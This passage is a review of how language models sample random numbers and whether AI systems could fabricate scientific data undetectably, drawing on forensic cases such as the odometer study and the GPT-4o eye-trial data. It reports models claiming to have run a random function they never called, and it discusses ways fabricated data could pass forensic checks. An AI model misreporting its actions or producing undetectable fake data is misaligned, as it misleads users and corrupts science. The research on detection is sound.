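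The method also made a model harder to predict in rock-paper-scissors. Its average score was close to zero against ten programs designed to exploit patterns in an opponent's moves. It did worse when prompted only to vary its moves.

The method can fail if the model uses too little of the string. On fair coin flips, QwQ-32B did slightly worse with this method than with the ordinary prompt. Of 1,000 strings it wrote for this task, 947 began with 7. In 50 responses, it based the answer on the first character alone. The string began with 7 in 45 of those responses, and 43 of the 45 gave tails.

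The method's main drawbacks are extra text and more chances for arithmetic mistakes. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's distance was 0.446 with a string of 8 characters, 0.141 with 24 and 0.264 with 128. Misaki and Akiba suggest that longer strings led to more arithmetic mistakes. Small models had more trouble. On fair coin flips, Qwen3-1.7B's error was about five times as large with the method as without it, by another measure of distance.

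### Comparing two strings

The strings themselves are often far from random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models for 1,000 strings of 16 characters each. No model used the 95 available characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them.

Uneven use of characters may not matter much, because adding up the codes removes mild biases. Repetition is a more serious problem. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". An identical opening adds the same amount to every sum, so only the remaining characters can make the answers vary. If half of the 16 characters in the earlier example were fixed, the limit on the distance from uniform would rise from 0.0004 to 0.025.

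Guo and colleagues propose that the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. Sixteen comparisons give a 16-digit binary number, which the model divides by 2¹⁶ to get a value between 0 and 1. It then converts this value to a number from the required distribution.

If both characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher code, even if the model produces some characters much more often than others. The only remaining bias comes from ties, which count as 0. If one comparison in 20 is a tie, 47.5 percent of comparisons give a 1.

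The table compares the methods on a normal distribution. Each figure is the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures, averaged over five sets of 200 answers. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a set fails the test if its gap is above about 0.096.

| Model | Direct answer | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.653 | 0.476 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.485 | 0.232 | 0.095 |
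| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.185 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.234 | 0.120 |

Guo and colleagues tested these five models on five distributions. The two-string method had the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution, but its average gap was below the threshold in only 12. The one-string method did worse than a direct answer in six combinations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-string method, because Misaki and Akiba designed it mainly for choices among a few options and got their best result with 24 characters, not 16.

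The two-string method depends on the strings being independent, which is doubtful because the model writes both in one response. To see how much this mattered, Guo and colleagues replaced the model's strings with ones from a random number generator and had a program do all the calculations. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap was 0.137 with Claude Opus 4.6's own shuffled strings and 0.055 with the randomly generated ones. With the randomly generated strings, the gap was below the threshold in every case tested.

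Most of the remaining error therefore came from the strings rather than the arithmetic. MiniMax-M2.5 got all 16 comparisons right in less than a quarter of its attempts, yet its later calculations barely changed the size of the gap in four of the five distributions. Calculation mistakes don't bias the results if they are as likely to raise the number as to lower it.

### Starting from a supplied random number

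The user can avoid biased strings by putting a random number in the prompt, so that the model only has to convert it. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and asked for one of seven colours. The model multiplied the number by 7, rounded down to 4 and chose purple, which was at position 4 in the list, counting from zero.

For a normal distribution, the model has to find the value that a given share of the distribution lies below. When Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a share of 0.025 and a normal distribution with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, it answered −24.96. This is correct, because about 2.5 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

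Larger models converted the numbers more reliably. For digits from 0 to 9, answers from Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for a uniform distribution. For the normal distribution, the 4-billion-parameter model failed badly, but the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters passed. Gemini 3.0 Pro also did well on a mixture of two normal distributions.

Without a supplied number, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B failed the same tests, so what they lacked was the randomness, not the method.

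Misaki and Akiba also tried supplying random strings to DeepSeek-R1. This improved its answers, but on uneven choices it still did better with strings it wrote itself. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model writes strings that are easier for it to use. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, generated strings may have done better than the model's own because a program handled the calculations.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether models could work through a random number generator by reasoning, with no way to run code. They put the generator's code and a seed (its starting value) in the prompt. The table shows how often a model's digit from 0 to 9 matched the generator's.

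| Model | Correct digits |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% |

The models did poorly with a generator for normally distributed numbers, which needs two random draws for each value. By the second draw, the calculation involved multiplying very large numbers, which the models often got wrong.

This method also needs a different seed for each request. When Gu and colleagues asked the models to choose their own seeds, the models favoured certain ones, so the answers were biased again. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write out a long calculation for each number. Gu and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a separate generator that keeps track of its state from one request to the next.

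### Training on the distribution itself

Training can change the model's biased probabilities, which the other methods leave as they are. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, to draw from distributions described in the prompt. The randomness still comes from sampling tokens, but the model can answer without first writing a string or doing arithmetic.

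For each prompt, the model gives 64 separate answers, and each answer earns

reward = 2 × (target probability − share of the other 63 answers that match it)

Suppose the prompt asks for a random digit and 31 of the 64 answers are 7. Each 7 matches 30 of the other 63 answers, a share of 0.476, so its reward is 2 × (0.1 − 0.476), or −0.75. A digit that appears only once has a reward of 2 × (0.1 − 0), or 0.2. Training then makes 7 less likely and the rare digits more likely.

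Unlike the ordinary rewards described earlier, this one falls as an answer becomes more common. Arabi and colleagues also tried scoring groups of answers as a whole, but this didn't reduce the typical error, even on most of the distributions used in training. The training method compares the answers in a group with each other, so the model learns nothing if they all get the same score. Splitting the answers into smaller groups avoids identical scores but still doesn't reward an answer for being too rare.

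The table shows the median error before and after training. Each figure is the total variation distance minus the distance expected from a perfect random generator with the same number of answers, so zero is the best expected result.

| Distributions tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| Same types with new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| New types | 0.589 | 0.376 |

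The first two rows leave out one type, the Zipf distribution, in which a few outcomes are common and many are rare. The new types included the highest roll among several dice. Training removed 79 percent of the error on the distributions it used but only 36 percent on the new types, so the model only partly learned a general skill. Large errors can remain even on simple tasks. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8 to 4.1 percent, still about eight times too high.

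The training took about an hour on one graphics processor and hardly changed the model's scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Arabi and colleagues also trained the model directly on the correct probabilities. This worked better for new parameters, with an error of 0.094, but it lowered the knowledge score by 10 percentage points and the instruction score by 23.

In a separate experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on opinion surveys and on drawing coloured balls from an urn, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. The error on a new task about book preferences fell by 61 to 72 percent, but the knowledge score also fell by 2.1 points. These tasks had at most six options, and the researchers trained only one small model, so their results don't show how well the method would work on continuous measurements or on the largest chat models.

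### Running code

The simplest solution is for the model to write a short program that calls a random number generator. Guo and colleagues cite research by Karanjai and others in which Python's generators passed more than 87 percent of a standard set of randomness tests, while the best language model passed fewer than a third. They also cite a 2024 study by Silva in which models played games of chance and strategy better when they could run code.

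Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python and told them they could use code. The models' programs always called Python's random-integer function, but the answers were still far from uniform. The code ran in a fresh environment each time, which probably started the generator from the same seed.

The answers improved when the prompt also told the models to set a different seed on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction reliably, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes didn't. Seeding from the clock can also give several requests the same seed if they run at almost the same moment. A single program that produces the whole list avoids both problems, because the generator continues from one number to the next.

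Gu and colleagues' prompt mentioned running code, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would do so without a hint. Misaki and Akiba told DeepSeek-R1 to use two random-number tools in a test of varied writing, but the model often gave the wrong function name or inputs.

There is some evidence that models don't reliably use a generator even when a user asks for one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a chat in which a user asked a model to call a random function to choose moves in a chess-like game. The model replied as if it had called one, saying that it had returned 3. DeepSeek-R1 did much the same in Coronado-Blázquez's tests. None of these studies measured how often a model that can run code does so when a user asks only for a random number. Users who need random numbers are therefore safer asking for code and checking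 that the model ran it.

A system that includes both a language model and a working random number generator can produce unbiased numbers, so the bias in the model's direct answers doesn't limit what the whole system can do. Guo and colleagues fairly object that a model that needs a program to draw a random number still lacks the ability itself.

### Independence and realistic data

Most of these experiments tested the marginal distribution of the answers, which is how often each value occurs regardless of order or relation to other values. They used separate requests, so the answers were independent unless the requests shared a seed, which probably happened in Gu and colleagues' code environment.

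The results are weaker evidence about long lists that a model writes in one response. The model's context would then include the earlier numbers and strings, so it might avoid repeats as it does in ordinary lists. A test of such a list would need to check the order of the numbers as well as how often each one appears. A program that produces the whole list doesn't have this problem.

Realistic data also need the right relations between values. Guo and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B describe people whose gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour should each follow a stated distribution. The target standard deviation for height was 10 cm. It was 6.2 cm when the model answered directly and 11.9 cm with the two-string method, which also brought the share of men close to the target. The distributions of ethnicity and coat colour still differed noticeably from their targets.

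Even if all four had matched, the people wouldn't have been realistic. The model used a separate pair of strings for each attribute, and the prompt gave the same height distribution for everyone, so men and women would have had the same average height. A better prompt could give men and women different height distributions, but the user or the model would have to know those distributions, because a random number generator can't supply them.

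## Whether a capable system could fabricate data undetectably

A language model that can run code can produce digits with none of the habits that digit tests look for. One argument goes further and concludes that any data such a system fabricates would be undetectable. It has four premises:

1. Digit traces come from the fabricator's habits, not from fabrication as such.
2. A capable system can obtain unbiased digits.
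3. It can reproduce the other regularities of honest data, such as the relations between variables.
4. The examiner has only the numbers.

In this section, fabricated data are "undetectable" if an examiner with a specified set of information and tests can't tell them from honest data better than by guessing. The same data could be undetectable to a reviewer who sees only a table of averages but obvious to an investigator who has the laboratory's notebooks.

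The premise about habits is mostly right. Ten-sided dice produce the same distribution of digits whether someone rolls them for a game or records the rolls as measurements. But the fabricator's method can also leave traces. In the rat study described earlier, the extra digit was always 5, apparently because the researcher had averaged other rats' weights. A random number generator can leave traces too.

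The premise about unbiased digits is well supported, because a program can call a random number generator, so the argument depends on the last two premises. The conclusion follows if the system reproduces the regularities of honest data exactly and the examiner has no other evidence. If the system only approximates those regularities, the fabrication may be detectable, because a small error can become visible in a large dataset.

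### Random mileages in an insurance study

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published three studies on whether people report more honestly if they sign a promise of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. In the third, a field experiment that Ariely supervised, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported the current odometer readings of up to four cars each. Subtracting an earlier reading gave the miles driven. Customers who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles (10.3 percent) than those who signed at the bottom, which suggested that they were hiding less of their driving.

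In 2020, the same five authors and two others reported that the 2012 paper's two laboratory studies didn't replicate. They also posted the data from the field experiment. Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and worked with Data Colada, the blog that had questioned the hand-sanitizer weights. In 2021, they published four anomalies in the data and concluded that someone had fabricated it.

The first anomaly was the distribution of miles driven. Real mileages bunch around a moderate figure, because few people drive very little or very far. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car, 1,313 customers had driven between 40,000 and 45,000 miles and 1,339 had driven between 45,000 and 50,000, but nobody had driven further. The distribution did not differ significantly from uniform (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p = 0.84), and neither did those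 for the other three cars. A spreadsheet function that returns random whole numbers up to 50,000 would produce this pattern.

The last digits of the new readings were also suspicious because they were too evenly distributed. People often round large numbers when they report them by hand, and multiples of 100 and 1,000 were far more common among the earlier readings than expected by chance. The new readings had no such excess, so customers were apparently as likely to write 17,498 as 17,500.

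A standard test for uniform last digits would have passed the readings that seem to come from a generator and flagged the genuine earlier ones, because customers had rounded many of them.

An examiner who knows to look for rounding can sometimes tell honest readings from generated ones with only a short list. Suppose one driver in five rounds to the nearest hundred. About 21 percent of honest readings then end in 00, compared with 1 percent of readings from a generator. In a list of twenty readings, the chance that none ends in 00 is less than 1 percent if the readings are honest and about 82 percent if they are generated.

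The other two anomalies were in the earlier readings. For the first car, 6,744 of them were in the font Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars closely matched a Cambria customer whose earlier readings were higher for every car, but by less than 1,000 miles. Round numbers were common in the Calibri readings but not in the Cambria ones. Data Colada concluded that someone had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading. None of a million simulations produced two halves this similar by chance.

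This case shows that fabricated data can be detected even when a random number generator produces unbiased digits. The person who used the generator chose the wrong distribution and forgot that drivers round their mileage. The case is weaker evidence that a fabricator who knows how drivers report mileage would be caught, because such a person could have avoided both mistakes.

### The eye-surgery trial of 2023

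In November 2023, researchers reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to fabricate clinical trial data. The system could write and run Python code, so it had access to a random number generator. *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a *Nature* news article reposted by AiScholar, reports that they asked for data comparing two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and told the model to make one operation look better. It produced data on 160 men and 140 women that favoured that operation. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar outcomes for both operations for up to two years.

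*Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to check the data. Many participants had names that didn't match their recorded sex. Measurements from before and after the operation were uncorrelated, both for eyesight and for the imaging test. Too many of the ages ended in 7 or 8, although the imaging values passed a check for non-random patterns.

The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* reports further flaws: no values were missing, some planned surgeries fell on weekends, and too many patients were 17. But it differs from Wilkinson and Lu on the correlations. It says that eyesight before and after the operation wouldn't be expected to correlate highly, and that the relations between variables looked good overall. It adds that data from a real trial would have been very helpful for comparison.

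Most of these flaws were unrelated to people's or models' favourite digits. An examiner could find the mismatched names or the weekend operations by reading the rows. The ages are the exception, but they could have come from a poor program or from numbers the model wrote itself.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Some of the same researchers later tested whether a language model could avoid such flaws if it knew about them. For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), they had GPT-4o fabricate 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 tests and found signs of fabrication in 103 (33.9 percent). Mismatched names and weekend visits accounted for 12 each, and repetitive last digits for 7.

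They then built a custom version of ChatGPT with detailed instructions based on these results and had it make 12 new datasets. This time, the tests found only 14 signs (4.6 percent) and four datasets passed as authentic.

The new datasets may have done even better than this suggests. Each went through about 25 tests, 304 in all. If genuine data failed each test 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, 12 genuine datasets would show about 15 signs of fabrication, and only about three would pass every test. But genuine data would rarely fail some tests, such as the one for mismatched names, so only a comparison with genuine datasets could show whether 14 signs is unusual. Taloni and colleagues also designed the instructions around their own tests, so the datasets might fail others.

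More recently, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) compared invented patients with real ones in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*. They wanted to create practice data for medical researchers, not to deceive anyone. They gave three models the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of nine quantities, such as age and length of stay, from the records of 1,000 people with hip fractures in Japanese hospitals. They also gave the proportions for three categorical variables, including sex, but no correlations. Each model then wrote records for 1,000 imaginary patients, with instructions to make the relations between variables clinically plausible.

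| Measure | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the means, in standard deviations | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average error in 36 correlations | – | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest error in a correlation | – | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |
| Correlation between amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
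| Correlation between days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

Two random samples of 1,000 patients from the same population would also differ slightly. Their means would be about 0.036 standard deviations apart on average, and their correlations would typically differ by no more than about 0.036. All three models made much larger errors in the correlations.

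Gemini's means have the opposite problem. They are far closer to the supplied figures than the means of a new, honestly collected sample would be. If a fabricator copied the averages from a published study, an examiner who found that study could notice the match.

A reader could spot some errors without the real records. In Claude's data, the amount of rehabilitation was almost unrelated to the length of stay, although patients who stay longer have time for more sessions. Twenty-four of Claude's patients had more rehabilitation than was possible during their stay, even at nine units a day, the maximum under Japan's fee rules.

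Other errors are harder to see, because data can have the right mean and standard deviation but the wrong distribution. Gemini matched the real mean of 15.9 and standard deviation of 26.6 at admission on a 0-to-100 scale of independence. But a quarter of its fabricated patients scored above 26, while a quarter of the real patients scored above 15.

Each model produced only one dataset, so another attempt might have gone better or worse. Momosaki and colleagues didn't ask the models to run code, and they couldn't tell whether the services ran any without showing it. The models had limited information, and a system that was also given the real correlations would probably have reproduced them better.

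Data generated by a program can be too tidy. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026), a language model wrote programs to simulate measurements on an electrical circuit. In the real experiment, separate measurement errors left a typical mismatch of 0.006 ohms between the recorded values and the formula that connects them. In the simulated data, the mismatch was about 100 trillion times smaller, no bigger than a computer's rounding error. Giving the model the full experimental procedure didn't help, and the resulting voltages all stayed in the wrong range.

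Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data for experiments that differ enough from their training data. One circuit is too little evidence for such a general claim. A program can also simulate measurement error, so the exact fit was a fault in these programs, not a limit on all programs.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested whether fabrication can be detected from a published paper alone. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers on language technology with invented results, and compared their tables with those in 1,012 genuine papers. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables could only partly tell the invented ones from the genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

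Software did much better. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to measure how surprising each table's headings and digits were. The headings in invented tables were about as conventional as those in genuine ones, but the numbers were more surprising relative to the headings. The invented tables also had more repeated values, more neatly sorted columns and fewer decimal places. A classifier that combined such features reached an AUROC of 0.987.

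The classifier did worse on 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2, with an AUROC of 0.883. At a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of genuine papers, it caught 93.3 percent of GPT-4o's papers but only 21.8 percent of GPT-5.2's. Either GPT-5.2 produces more realistic tables, or the classifier had learned patterns specific to GPT-4o, the only model whose papers it was trained on. Training it on papers by GPT-5.2 would help distinguish these explanations.

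For GPT-5.2, a flag from the classifier makes the odds that a paper is fabricated only about four times higher, because the classifier also flagged 5.4 percent of genuine papers. If 2 percent of papers were fabricated, about 8 percent of flagged papers would be fabricated.

### A fabricator who knows the true distribution

These experiments show how well current systems imitate honest data, but a future system might do better. Two thought experiments show how well any test could detect data fabricated by such a system.

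Suppose a fabricator draws a whole dataset from the exact distribution of honest data, including its rounding, missing values, measurement errors and all relations between variables. Fabrication and honest work are then equally likely to produce any given dataset, so a test that uses only the numbers must flag both kinds at the same rate. If it flags 5 percent of honest datasets, it also flags 5 percent of fabricated ones, so a flag is not evidence of fabrication.

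Better statistical methods couldn't change this. But the fabricator would need to know far more than a researcher normally does before an experiment. And because data drawn from the true distribution tend to show the true effect, fabricating them could save the cost of an experiment but wouldn't reliably support a false claim.

To avoid detection, a fabricator who wants to support a false claim must draw numbers from the distribution that honest data would have if the claim were true. An examiner who doesn't know whether the claim is true can't detect the fabrication from the numbers, however many there are, but someone who repeats the experiment can.

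### A fabricator who only estimates it

Suppose the fabricator has a good but imperfect estimate of the distribution. A test's advantage is the share of fabricated datasets it flags minus the share of honest ones it flags, so guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The best possible test's advantage equals the total variation distance between the distribution of whole fabricated datasets and that of whole honest ones.

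That distance is often hard to calculate for a large dataset, but another measure gives a limit on it. If an honest record x has probability P(x), and the fabricator's estimate of that probability is Q(x), the divergence between the two distributions is

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is measured in nats, which means the formula uses natural logarithms. At a divergence of 0.001 nats, the true distribution gives a typical honest record a probability only about 0.1 percent higher than the fabricator's estimate does.

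For independent records, the divergences add up, so n records have a total divergence of nD. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the advantage of any test:

advantage ≤ √(nD/2)

If the divergence is 0.001 nats per record, the formula limits a test's advantage to √0.05, or about 0.22, with 100 records. With 2,000 records, the formula gives 1, which is no limit because no test can have an advantage greater than 1.

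With 2,000 records, the inequality no longer rules out a successful test, but it doesn't guarantee one. The actual advantage depends on the kind of error. Suppose the fabricator invents people's heights and gets everything right except the average, which is 0.45 cm too high. If heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the divergence is about 0.001 nats per person.

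| Records | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Best test's advantage for the heights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | none | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | none | 0.97 |

With 2,000 records, the best test flags 84 percent of fabricated datasets and 16 percent of honest ones. Averaging largely cancels out the chance differences between people but leaves the error, because every invented height comes from the same shifted distribution.

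Real errors can be much larger than 0.001 nats. In the earlier example, where one driver in five rounds to the nearest hundred, ignoring the rounding produces a divergence of about 0.19 nats per reading when the examiner averages over the invented readings. Pinsker's inequality also holds for this version of the measure, and the limit disappears after 11 readings. Even the difference between Gemini's correlation of 0.84 between rehabilitation and length of stay and the real 0.73 amounts to roughly 0.06 nats per patient under the usual normal model. For that error alone, the limit disappears after about 35 patients.

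The calculation overstates what a real examiner could detect, though, because the best test requires exact knowledge of both the honest distribution and the fabricator's mistaken one. A real examiner has to estimate the honest distribution from other data, which may come from a different hospital or country.

Honest studies also differ from one another, and more records per study don't remove those differences. Suppose the average height in honest studies varies from town to town with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the averages in fabricated studies vary just as much but are 0.45 cm higher overall. Even with unlimited records from one study, the best test based on its average height has an advantage of only about 0.18. More records therefore keep improving detection only when the fabricator makes errors in features that vary little between honest studies.

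### Evidence beyond the numbers

Journals often have only the numbers to examine, and sometimes even less. Bernd Pulverer, the chief editor of *EMBO Reports*, told *Nature* that peer reviewers often don't fully reanalyse the data. More detailed records can make false data much easier to find. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors of *Anaesthesia* examined the individual patient data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44 percent of them. That figure depends on the editors' judgement, and the same article warns that fabricated patient records can look statistically plausible.

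A misconduct inquiry usually has evidence besides the numbers. In the odometer case, the fonts showed which rows were probably copies, and that information wasn't in the numbers. The file's properties named Ariely as its creator, but this doesn't show who altered the data. Data Colada said that the numbers couldn't show this either, and that Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the insurer could have done it.

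The insurer, The Hartford, at first told BuzzFeed News that it had found a small project with Ariely in its archives but couldn't locate any data. In 2023, it found the numbers it had supplied. According to NPR's *Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?*, it then said that someone had altered the data after it handed them over. Ariely has denied committing fraud. *An Unsettling Hint at How Much Fraud Could Exist in Science* quotes him as saying that his only involvement with the data was getting the file.

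Even if the mileages had followed a realistic distribution and been rounded realistically, the original file would have exposed the change. A comparison with records that someone else holds can expose invented numbers, however realistic they are.

According to the blog post that examined the fake eye-surgery trial, it would have had no entry in a study registry, and an investigator who asked for a backup dataset or the written procedures would have found neither. A real trial also leaves appointment records, bills and patients who remember their operations. Laboratory instruments often keep logs of when they ran and what they measured, so a result without a matching entry needs an explanation.

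A capable system might fabricate some of these records too. Ophthalmology Times' *Researchers explore ChatGPT4o's ability to generate realistic retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's first attempts at photographs of the retina were unconvincing but became more realistic after the researchers uploaded a real one. A raw file is therefore much stronger evidence if the researcher had no opportunity to change it, as with a log on a hospital's server, than if the researcher supplied it only after questions arose.

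Replication tests the claim, not the data. The 2020 paper reported six studies that failed to reproduce the laboratory results on signing first, including one direct replication of an original study. A failed replication doesn't prove fabrication, because it can have an innocent cause, such as a chance result in the original study. A fabricator may also have guessed the right answer, so a successful replication doesn't prove that the original data were genuine. But replication can correct a false claim even if nobody finds out how the original numbers were produced.

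In this case it also led to the discovery, because the authors posted the old data alongside the new. They hadn't tried to repeat the field experiment. They had noticed that the two groups' odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles on average before anyone signed anything, but they suspected that customers hadn't been assigned at random.

### What a system could do and what it would do

A system that could fabricate realistic data may not do so by default. GPT-4o's invented eye studies improved because researchers gave it detailed instructions, which they could write only after analysing the flaws in its first attempts. Someone who simply asks for a dataset will probably get something closer to those first attempts.

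A model that can describe a distribution can still fail to sample from it. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. It answered 1 in all 200 calls, which avoided the excluded numbers but did not match the requested probabilities. A system that writes invented measurements directly into a table may likewise keep them within a plausible range but repeat certain values too often.

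A system could fabricate data without planning to deceive an examiner. If it made up a measurement, as DeepSeek-R1 made up the output of a random number function, it would have skipped the step that gives unbiased digits. A digit test that accounted for the biases of models as well as people might then detect the fabrication.

Models that write a program whenever someone asks for data would leave fewer of these traces, even if nobody was trying to hide anything. Their habits could still affect the program's assumptions. For instance, the circuit data had no measurement error because the model hadn't included any. An examiner would then learn more by comparing the data with how such measurements normally behave than by counting digits.

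A system that could fabricate data might still refuse to do so. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* (2026) describes a test of 13 language models with requests ranging from genuine curiosity to open fraud. xAI's Grok offered to write a completely fictional paper, while Anthropic's Claude usually pushed back. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that all major models could help with fraud or junk science, and that the Claude models were the most resistant to repeated requests.

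A model's refusals can't prevent all such misuse, because invented data also have honest uses. Momosaki and colleagues wanted imaginary patients so that researchers could test their analysis programs before getting access to real records. A fabricator could make the same request without revealing a plan to present the imaginary patients as real in a paper.
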